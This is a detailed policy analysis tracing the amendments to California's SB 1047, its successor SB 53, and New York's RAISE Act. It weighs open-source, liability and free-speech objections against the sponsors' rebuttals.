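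The rules on causation kept some of the original comparison. The enrolled text covered only harms that the developer's creation or release of a model had caused or materially enabled. Calvin explained that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have made a dangerous model from scratch just as easily. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, the model had to carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it, which probably excluded the phishing email again.

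SB 53, the 2025 law, dropped the "ordinary person" test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A published virology paper is therefore excluded even if only specialists can follow it, but a new plan that a model assembles from twenty such papers is not. This wording is better than the August version of SB 1047 because it depends on what the model has added, and nobody has to decide what an ordinary person can understand.

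### Reasonable care, perjury and penalties

Amendments twice relaxed the standard developers had to meet. In March, a developer who wanted to avoid the bill's heavier duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had dangerous capabilities. The 5 June version instead required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* included this change among that month's narrowing amendments. In August, further amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

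The last change, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", matters more than the similar wording suggests. If a developer tests a model thoroughly and a stranger uses an unforeseen trick a year later to get instructions for a weapon, the developer has arguably failed under the first standard because its assurance turned out to be wrong, but under the second it can cite its testing in its defense. The enrolled text listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had objected to "reasonable assurance" in a letter a week before the August amendments, so the new wording addressed one of their complaints, whether or not the letter prompted it.

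Amendments removed the bill's threat of perjury in two stages. The June committee accepted that developers could not sensibly swear to a model's safety before training it. It therefore abolished the oath, along with the exemption from heavier duties that developers got by swearing it, so all developers now had the full set of duties. They still had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury when they released a model and every year afterwards. The August amendments replaced those certificates with unsworn "statements of compliance" to the attorney general, although Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply.

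The amendments roughly reversed the conditions for fines and injunctions. In the spring, the attorney general could seek fines without showing any harm, but had to show harm or an imminent threat to get an injunction. Under the enrolled text, the attorney general could seek an injunction over any violation of the bill, but large fines required actual harm or an imminent risk. The basis for those fines also changed, from the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, to the cost of the computing power used to train it. For the $120 million model in the example, the maximum was $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for later ones.

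This was a poor trade for anyone worried about prior restraint, because an injunction, unlike a fine imposed afterwards, can stop a publication. Calvin argued that the bill did not need its own limit on injunctions because California courts already grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The August text also dropped deletion and full shutdown from its list of remedies, but it let a court order "any other relief" it thought appropriate.

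### Changes that made the free-speech objections stronger

In June, the committee removed the rule against starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. That weakened Chamber of Progress' claim that the bill restrained the "creation" of speech. But the same amendments replaced the duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a plain prohibition, which made the bill look more like a prior restraint on publication. Staff presented the change as a clarification, and they were probably right about what Wiener had meant, but a ban that the state can clearly enforce is much easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than a duty to try one's best.

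The prohibition survived every later amendment and became broader. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that it applied to commercial and public use but did not mention private use, which left companies unsure about models they kept in-house. The enrolled text covered in-house use too, banning any use of a dangerous model except for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. It also extended the ban on release to "foreseeably public" use.

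The June text also came close to requiring a licence. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. This was close to the permission to publish that encryption programmers had fought over in the 1990s. The same committee's staff wrote that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime", which was true in the sense that no official approved each model. The enrolled text brought audits forward to 2026 but made them annual compliance reviews, and developers no longer needed a certificate to release a model. Dropping that requirement was probably the summer's most useful change for the bill's constitutional prospects, and Calvin's overview did not mention it.

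In the August amendments, Wiener's side removed the threat of prison for a false certificate but made the bill more open to compelled-speech objections by requiring companies to say more in public about their products' dangers. The earlier version had developers send their safety protocols to a state office. The amended bill also required them to publish those protocols and their auditors' reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The annual statement to the attorney general had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the developer's protocol would not prevent them. Ball thought that an open-weight developer would in practice have to tell the state every year that open models were less secure than closed ones.

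### The regulator and the open-source seat

The bill originally created a Frontier Model Division to write guidance, receive developers' certificates and advise the attorney general. The division also had to appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI, which would write voluntary testing guidelines for harmless open models and study incentives, such as tax credits, for their developers. In June, the Assembly committee gave the division more power, including over the computing thresholds, which it could now change. To keep that power in check, the committee put the division under a five-member board with one member from the open-source community.

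The August amendments abolished the division and the advisory committee. Calvin described the division's removal as a response to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The state's Government Operations Agency took over the thresholds, the guidance and new rules for auditors, all subject to the board's approval. The board grew to nine members to make room for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, which cut the single open-source member's share of the votes from a fifth to a ninth. Board members could have no financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the open-source seat could not have gone to an employee of Meta, the most prominent company publishing the weights of very large models.

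The agency had to consult the open-source community when it set thresholds and audit rules, but overall, open-source developers had a smaller formal role in the enrolled text than in the June version.

The amendments addressed some of the EFF's complaints about drafting and customer records. They had removed the undefined phrase "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by 5 June, and the enrolled text limited safety incidents to events that "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm. But the bill kept the catch-all for harms of comparable severity and the customer-record rules for cluster operators, although operators could now let a company give a corporate contact instead of a named person.

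### How critics and supporters reacted

Anthropic gave the August amendments their most important endorsement, though a cautious one. In July it had taken a formal "support if amended" position. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* listed its requests, which included ending the Frontier Model Division, removing criminal terms such as "perjury", barring penalties unless there was harm or imminent risk, and dropping the rules on cloud customers. Wiener largely accepted the first three. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm, and about how the agency, the auditors and the "reasonable care" standard would work together.

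Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, continued to oppose the bill. In the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he said the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for universities and open-source communities. The second criticism is mostly fair for the August amendments, whose main changes matched what Anthropic had asked for. But the $10 million floor did protect academics and startups that modify open models, and Wald's remark leaves out the June change to the shutdown duty, which had addressed one of the open-source community's loudest complaints.

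Supporters overstated how far the amendments resolved open-source concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported in September that Wiener cited the $10 million threshold and the phrase "controlled by the developer" as evidence that the bill reflected those concerns. A later Carnegie Endowment account (2024) reported that supporters went further, arguing that amendments had "substantially resolved" them. That was true for people who download and adapt models. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that other people's modifications would not make its model dangerous, and could not publish the weights if an unreasonable risk remained. This mattered to people downstream too, because they can only adapt models that somebody releases. Shortly before the August amendments, Kevin McKinley, a state policy manager at Meta, had told the newspaper's editorial board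 that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

The August amendments did not satisfy every opponent. Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the Frontier Model Division still existed "in all but name", because the board and the agency kept its main functions. He feared that juries would in practice hold developers of open models liable however careful they had been. Anthropic had proposed, as he read its letter, that a developer's safety plan should largely decide whether it was liable, but the enrolled text made the plan only one factor among several. He also objected that some ways of making a model harder to misuse might make it perform worse, and that the bill did not specify how much performance a developer of open models had to give up.

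But Ball's main objection was that nobody had yet shown frontier models to be dangerous enough to justify any law of this kind. He granted that if they were, the amended SB 1047 would be among the "lightest touch ways" of dealing with them. He even wondered whether he was simply reacting to any compromise on a bill he considered fundamentally flawed. Wiener could not have satisfied him by changing the text without new evidence about the models.

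Other opponents acknowledged the amendments but continued to oppose the bill. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener and the Assembly with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling its requirements premature. The AI Alliance also remained opposed.

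Anthropic told Newsom that a law on catastrophic risk should do as little collateral damage as possible, and that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because "the bill's proponents underrated this issue until very late in the process". The dates support the criticism. The bill passed the Senate with a shutdown duty that extended to other people's computers, and the $10 million floor was added less than two weeks before the Assembly's final vote.

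## Conceding by redesign: SB 53 and the RAISE Act as disclosure laws

Even after a summer of amendments, SB 1047 still banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 53 never contained such a ban and lets a company release any model, provided that the company publishes how it judged the risks and follows its own safety plan. The RAISE Act included a release ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Hochul's rewrite removed it.

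This was a much larger concession than any Wiener had made in 2024, and it left little for the prior-restraint objection to apply to. But officials in both states mostly gave reasons other than free speech for the change. Newsom's experts wanted better evidence about risk, companies complained about cost and trade secrets, and Hochul thought the New York bill was not specific enough. The problems of open-source developers came up in only a few places.

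### Spring 2025: whistleblowers and CalCompute

SB 53's first version, limited to whistleblower protections and CalCompute, was close to what the EFF had asked for in 2024. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the EFF was not among the supporters the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) listed in April.

The whistleblower half of SB 53 protected speech. The bill's three sponsoring groups told the committee that AI companies often make employees sign agreements forbidding almost any disclosure that the law does not explicitly protect. They added that whistleblower statutes usually protect people who report a violation of a law or regulation, but few regulations apply to AI companies, so an employee who sees something dangerous may have no violation to report. SB 53 barred developers from using such agreements against employees who reported a critical risk to the attorney general,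 federal authorities or a colleague with the power to fix it. If an employee sued over retaliation and showed that the report had contributed to it, the company had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Wiener told the committee that great innovations happen when bright people have the resources they need "and the freedom to speak their minds". This was a clever way to reopen the subject after a veto, because a civil-liberties group could hardly object. The Senate passed the bill 37–0. But under the bill, the public would have learned about a dangerous model only if an employee came forward.

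### The working group's case for disclosure

The experts Newsom convened after his veto published their final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047 in a 2024 essay for *Fortune*, partly because she expected it to hurt open-source development.

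The group argued for disclosure because AI companies know more about their models' dangers than anyone else, and the tobacco industry had shown what can happen when companies keep such knowledge to themselves. It wanted developers to disclose the risks they found and the measures they took, and independent experts to examine the models. It also proposed that the state collect reports of serious incidents. Developers would have to file these reports, and users could do so voluntarily. The group suggested that whistleblower protections might also cover conduct that is dangerous but legal.

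This gave Wiener an answer to the veto. Newsom had written that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and a disclosure law would produce some of the missing evidence. This argument doesn't depend on the First Amendment. It is also the best-documented reason for the redesign, because Wiener told the Assembly that he had drawn SB 53's new duties from the group's recommendations.

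The California Chamber of Commerce also quoted the experts when it opposed Wiener's SB 53, which applied only to large developers. The passage it used cautioned against rules based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models. The bill's sponsors acknowledged that the experts had not endorsed any particular legislation. The final law departed from the experts' advice by setting a revenue threshold and leaving out independent audits.

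### July: publish the plan and explain the release

On 8 July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require large developers to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how they tested for catastrophic risks, what they did to reduce them and how they protected unreleased weights. They would also have to publish a transparency report on each new model, with the results of their risk assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered the new text on 16 July and amended it further with his agreement.

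The 8 July text of SB 53 required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose a company found that its new model could give expert help with making a nerve agent. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 would have allowed it and left customers, journalists and legislators to judge the company's explanation. The committee then extended the duty to explain to every new model. The committee's version was the one most open to a compelled-speech objection, because a company's reasons for releasing a model are more a matter of opinion than its test results.

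The committee also required large developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled, but did not require them to have that ability. Staff explained that nobody can fully shut down an open-weight model, so the question applied only to developers who had kept control. This is the clearest case in SB 53's history of legislators writing a clause to accommodate open-source models and giving that as their reason. By September, the list of topics a developer had to cover no longer included this question, which left no specific shutdown duty. About eighteen months earlier, the kill switch duty had extended to other people's computers.

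In other respects the committee made the bill stricter. It added annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. It also required developers to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous, and to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. But to spare startups, the committee limited the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal that month.

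The 8 July text had left the penalties blank, and the committee filled them in on a sliding scale. The maximum was $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, with 30 days to fix a first offence. The maximum rose to $1 million for a knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and to $10 million for repeating such a violation.

Staff argued for audits partly by pointing to the RAISE Act, which they thought required them. They seem to have read an old version, since their footnote linked to a print of the bill that predates the one New York's legislature passed. MultiState reports that an amendment had already removed the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine still described an annual audit as part of the act in December 2025, probably for the same reason.

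Industry groups objected mainly to the burden and dangers of publishing so much. Chamber of Progress, which had called SB 1047 an unconstitutional prior restraint, complained of "forced transparency". In the letter that the committee printed, it argued that publication would expose business secrets and help attackers, but it did not develop the complaint into a compelled-speech argument. It also criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the July text no longer used.

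The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a more careful version of the security argument, writing that describing cybersecurity practices in detail was almost like a bank posting the positions of its cameras online. They also argued that a developer could not be expected to report incidents involving a copy of its model that others had modified, because it does not control the system in which the incident happens.

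### September: which complaints the cuts answered

Legislators greatly narrowed the bill on 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen changes that narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Staff did not say which complaint each change addressed, but comparing the changes with the opponents' letters suggests what many of the changes were for.

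The best-known cuts had little to do with speech or open source. Removing the audits saved companies money and kept outsiders away from their internal records. It barely reduced compelled public speech, because the auditors' summaries would have gone to the attorney general and been exempt from public-records requests. It also made the disclosures less trustworthy. The committee had recognised this problem in July, when staff compared unaudited developers to students grading their own exams.

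Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million helped mid-sized companies, whether or not they published their weights, but did not help Meta. The September text also brought some developers back into the bill. In July, the bill imposed no publication duties on companies below the revenue threshold. The September text required any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even one with no revenue, to publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents. The basic report is not onerous, covering such things as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

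The top penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the new maximum applied to every violation. A company that published a document late could now, in theory, be fined $1 million. The July text had capped that fine at $10,000 and allowed 30 days to fix the problem. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about this. The final law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a $1 million fine for a clerical mistake seems unlikely.

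Legislators made other changes in response to complaints about trade secrets and security. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. In September, legislators replaced this with a requirement to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They also dropped the phrase "in specific detail" and allowed companies to put the required information in the model cards that many already publish. These changes reduced what companies had to tell the public, which made the law easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge. But opponents had asked for them on grounds of security, confidentiality and cost, and they did not mention the First Amendment in the letters that the committee printed.

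A few of the September changes affected speech more directly. Legislators dropped the requirement that a company explain publicly why it had decided to release a model. They required only summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under its safety plan, though these summaries still contain judgements.

Legislators also softened the rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The July text had no exception for honest mistakes, and the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to limit the rule to intentional or reckless falsehoods. The September text instead exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer that sincerely but unreasonably called its model safe could still be fined. The same set of amendments added the exemption, discussed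 earlier, for publicly accessible information.

One change reduced protection for speech. The July text protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers, but the September text removed contractors. Staff pointed out that this left outside testers and auditors, who are often best placed to find a model's flaws, with no whistleblower protection under the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked legislators not to count contractors as employees, because it feared confusion in employment law, but it had suggested another way to cover them. Legislators removed contractors without adopting that alternative.

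### What SB 53 asks of an open-weight developer

In its final form, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

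The law has no separate rules for open-weight models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing the weights counts as deployment and requires a transparency report. After that, the developer has few specific duties regarding the published copies. The developer does not have to be able to shut them down, and the cybersecurity part of its framework only has to cover unreleased weights.

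SB 53 places a much lighter burden on people who modify open models than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have given the full duties of a developer to the firm in the earlier example, which spent $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning another company's model. SB 53 appears to give it none, because a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. Because SB 53 no longer assigns responsibility for what a modified model might do, it doesn't need most of the provisions on derivatives, percentages and dollar floors that Wiener and his staff spent months negotiating in 2024.

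The original developer's position is less clear, and it is the part of the open-source objection that SB 53 leaves unanswered. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade group TechNet asked legislators to specify that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. Legislators did not add such a clause, so if a modified copy causes a catastrophe, the original developer may have to report it as an incident involving its model. This burden is modest, because the deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident and the September amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause death or injury.

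SB 53 can also restrict a release indirectly. The final text requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, and then releases one, it has broken the law. Unlike with SB 1047's ban, the company sets this limit itself and can change it if it publishes a justification. The requirement is weak because a company can comply by promising very little.

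Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A disclosure requirement makes such cuts visible, even if it cannot prevent them.

### The RAISE Act as passed

New York's legislators made the same concession later and less willingly. Their June 2025 bill had no shutdown duty but combined a release ban with penalties of up to $30 million. The AI Alliance was objecting to this kind of legal risk when it complained of a "de facto ban" on large open models.

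The sponsors had already given up other provisions. When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he circulated a memo calling for developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState, amendments removed the third-party review and the whistleblower protections before the bill reached Hochul. Bores's office believed New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

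The release ban was not among the four demands. MultiState's analyst added it as a fifth requirement when describing the bill. Bores may have thought it followed from having a safety plan, but its absence suggests that he did not see it as one of the bill's main selling points. That may have made it easier to give up in December.

### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. MultiState reports that she threatened either to replace its entire text with California's law or to veto it. She and Bores then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept some New York provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

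The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which carried out the agreement, repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article that omitted the release ban, among other provisions. Under the new article, a large developer must assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results, but no clause prohibits it from releasing a model because of those results. MultiState attributes the ban's removal to the governor's amendments. It is less certain that Hochul objected to the ban in particular, because using California's text as the starting point would have removed it along with everything else California had left out.

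Hochul's published explanation did not mention speech, at least in the passages that Davis Wright Tremaine quoted. In her signing memo, she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This resembles the vagueness complaints that NetChoice and the AI Alliance had made in June. Vagueness can be a constitutional problem when a law restricts speech, but it is also an ordinary reason for a governor to want a clearer bill.

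The governor's memo addressed one open-source problem, which is how to report incidents involving a model that "an unaffiliated third party" has modified. According to a sentence quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the original developer's report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. This answers part of the complaint that California's business groups had made about SB 53, since a developer cannot say much about a system it does not run. However, the reporting section of the New York State Senate's final text does not include the sentence. The omission may not matter much, because a developer can presumably admit what it does not know without special permission. Still, the only recorded concession on modified models is in the memo, not in the reporting rules developers have to follow.

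Lobbying probably mattered more than either point. Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Gounardes also blamed lobbyists. Neither account identifies the arguments that persuaded Hochul. Companies could have objected to the release ban because of its cost, its uncertainty or its effect on open models, and they would have wanted the same amendment in each case.

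Hochul also faced pressure to sign the bill without changes. On 12 December, a week before she signed it, The Verge reported that more than 150 parents had sent her a letter asking for this. Some said they had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. The RAISE Act addressed much larger disasters and would have done little about those harms, but the letter is evidence that Hochul had political support for keeping the June text and chose to change it anyway.

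The federal government gave her another possible reason to copy California. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. In it, he complained of "50 discordant" state standards. Hedger's first objection to the RAISE Act was also that it would add to a patchwork of state laws. Adopting California's wording directly answered that complaint and, as a side effect, removed the release ban.

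Legislators also followed California in leaving out distilled models. The June bill had covered a distilled model if making it cost at least $5 million. Dropping the rule helps people who build smaller models from open-weight ones, but it can also leave a small model with some of a frontier model's dangerous abilities outside the law if its developer used little computing power to train it.

### How the two laws differ

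The two final laws are similar enough that a company complying with one will have done most of what it needs to comply with the other. Neither law restricts the release of a model on the grounds that it is dangerous. New York's penalties are higher for repeated violations, and its deadline for ordinary incident reports is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as rewritten |
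|---|---|---|
| Release ban | None | None based on danger, but large developers must file a disclosure statement first |
| Shutdown duty | None | None |
| Independent audits | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Open-weight developers | No separate rules; publishing weights counts as deployment | The same |

Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without having a current disclosure statement on file and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so a company like Meta may need to file before it makes a frontier model available to New Yorkers. MultiState notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the RAISE Act included the charge for the regulator's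 costs.

This only weakly resembles the licences that encryption programmers fought in the 1990s. The statement has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and the people officials can contact. It does not have to describe the model or persuade anyone that the model is safe, so filing it is more like registering a business than asking for permission to publish. However, the text lets the regulator decide what else the statement must contain. If officials used that power to demand safety evidence before a release, the requirement would be much more like the encryption licences.

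New York also requires companies to disclose more. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" topics such as risk thresholds and outside testing, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. California's legislators had removed similar language in September after businesses complained, so New York, which modeled its law on California's, restored part of the burden they had dropped.

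New York's list of required disclosures may also grow. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState says the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and a later bill in the New York State Senate would have the office review its regulations every year. In California, the Department of Technology consults the open-source community and others, but it can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

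## Rebutting: public letters and legal replies

Wiener kept changing SB 1047 in 2024 but also argued that many of its critics had misread it. On 20 May he published *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), a fairly friendly reply to weeks of criticism on social media. By 1 July he was angrier. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had set up stopsb1047.com, a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The startup accelerator Y Combinator had organised a letter from founders who claimed that developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener answered both companies in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). A few days later he told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the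 division is."

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent a fourteen-page reply from its chief legal officer on 2 August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, criticised the bill in a letter of 7 August, and Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). After Lofgren and seven other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, answered them in *Setting the Record Straight*.

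Wiener's side relied heavily on three claims: that the "kill switch" requirement did not apply to other people's copies of a model, that developers already owed a duty of care, and that the bill covered only the largest developers. The bill changed several times that summer, so a claim that was wrong in May could be accurate by August.

### The "kill switch" and other people's copies

In May, Wiener wrote that a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while it possessed the model, "not after it is open sourced". The bill's wording did not yet support him, because the April text still extended the duty to copies held by "a person". Wiener may have intended "a person" to mean the developer, since the developer had the duty. But a company deciding whether to publish its weights could not safely rely on that reading, and the phrase stayed in the bill until 5 June. A developer could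 avoid the duty if its model qualified for an exemption, but to qualify, it had to rule out dangerous capabilities even after other people modified the model.

By 1 July, Wiener had the stronger argument. The June amendments limited the duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", and he wrote that this made the point "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz disagreed because the definition containing that limit also listed "a covered model" without it. The firm quoted that line correctly but overlooked another definition. Under the Assembly committee's June text, even an unmodified copy of a covered model counted as a derivative, so a developer had a duty for a student's downloaded copy only if it controlled that copy.

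The description "crystal clear" was still too strong. When Wiener told Lofgren on 11 August that the bill "is clear" on this point, the line that Andreessen Horowitz had complained about was unchanged. The enrolled text shows that legislators added the missing words before the bill passed.

The firm also argued that developers could not know before training whether the bill would cover a model, and so would have to build a kill switch into every one. This is not very plausible, because coverage depended on the amount of computing power and its price, which a developer would budget for before spending $100 million on a training run. The firm also compared the kill switch to encryption backdoors, which hackers can exploit. That worry is more reasonable for a switch inside the model itself, but the Assembly committee's staff had explained that a developer could put the shutdown capability in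 the hardware that trained or ran the model.

The claim about open models persisted after it was corrected. In a 19 August interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, complained that Fei-Fei Li's letter against the bill had wrongly applied the shutdown duty to open-source models. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a commentary critical of the bill's opponents, Nancy Pelosi cited both Li and the House Democrats when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

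Winning the argument about the kill switch helped open-source developers less than Wiener suggested. In July he quoted the claim that the kill switch and the safety evaluations could together act as a "de facto ban" on open-source AI, but answered only the part about the kill switch. He added that the bill gave open-source developers an advisory council and a board seat, but did not mention that they would have to guard against what other people might do with modified copies of their models.

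Andreessen Horowitz thought the advisory body might even hurt open-source developers, because courts could use its guidelines to judge what was reasonable. This worry seems misplaced, since the body's testing guidelines were only for harmless models. But the firm was right that the bill contained no real exemption for open models.

Gandhi came closer to answering the main objection, telling the House Democrats that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. That was broadly true by then, but stripping out a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million.

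Calvin gave the best answer, because he admitted that the bill had a drawback. He asked his interviewer to suppose that Meta tests a future Llama 7 and finds that it can easily attack critical infrastructure through unknown software flaws. Meta releases the model with a safeguard that makes it refuse such requests, but someone removes the safeguard for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin did not think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility for something so foreseeable.

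Calvin pointed out that the bill required only reasonable care, and that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models. But he accepted that open-weight developers might find it harder to comply, and that critics could object to this in good faith. Wiener had made a stronger claim in July, writing that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development.

### The duty of care that developers already owe

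Wiener answered complaints about liability by saying that developers were already liable. In May he wrote that California's Civil Code requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee had cited section 1714(a) of the code as existing law. Anyone harmed by a model of any size could therefore sue its developer, though they might not win.

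Andreessen Horowitz replied that tort law, under which people sue over injuries, has limited force against software companies because contracts usually govern the use of their products. It quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, on barring negligence claims "for pure economic loss in deference to a contract". The quotation does not help the firm much, because SB 1047 was mainly about mass deaths and physical destruction, which are not pure economic loss, and the victims of a biological attack would not have signed a contract with the model's developer. Calvin similarly argued that an open-source licence can disclaim liability to the person who accepts it, but not to a stranger whom the model harms.

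The firm had a stronger argument when it said the bill created new liability, since the bill's duties and penalties went well beyond ordinary injury law. Wiener claimed in July that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had then occurred. That was wrong, because an imminent threat was enough for an injunction, as Wiener had explained in May, and fines apparently did not require harm.

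He also called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced. This comparison is misleading because the bill left every existing right to sue in place, so developers would have faced both the old liability and the new.

The scope of the existing duty is also uncertain. Wiener conceded in May that this area of law was "new and unsettled". Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, and they have treated dangerous information differently from dangerous products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who fell seriously ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. A developer could argue that a model's answers are more like that book than like a faulty car. Wiener's argument from ordinary injury law therefore again raises the question of whether AI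 is speech, which he did not discuss.

Y Combinator's claim about jail was much weaker than the complaints about civil liability. Wiener answered that an honest mistake about a model would not be perjury. Andreessen Horowitz largely accepted this but pointed out that company officers would have to swear to judgements about how large a harm might be and how likely their safeguards were to fail. The firm expected lawyers to advise officers to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. This argument comes close to a compelled-speech objection, although the firm did not present it as one.

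### Which developers the bill covered

Wiener wrote in May that the bill applied only to an extremely small set of developers, whose models cost over $100 million. The bill contained no dollar figure at the time. Its actual test, which he gave in brackets, was 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities". Legislators dropped the capabilities clause in June. It had tied coverage to a fixed 2024 standard of performance, so increasingly cheap models would have met it as training methods improved.

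Wiener had written that such models cost $100 million "today", and critics were right to worry about later years. He also promised that "teenagers tinkering with open model weights at home" would have no duties. This was true even in May, because the main duties applied only to original models.

The 5 June text added the $100 million minimum, so Wiener had more justification in July when he wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". Andreessen Horowitz found the remaining gap. The fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, as Wiener had partly acknowledged elsewhere in his letter. Legislators closed this gap in August by adding a $10 million minimum.

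The firm was less careful in its other arguments about scope. It claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way," but the June text imposed no developer duties on people who made only light modifications.

The firm also wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. It mistakenly counted the operations used in their original training, which exceeded 3 × 10^25. The threshold counted operations spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no model was covered yet.

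The firm's argument about the falling price of computing power held for fine-tuning but not for models trained from scratch. As computing got cheaper, more of those models would cost less than the $100 million minimum and be exempt. The firm also pointed out that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million. Calvin replied that a company able to spend that much on training one model can afford to test it.

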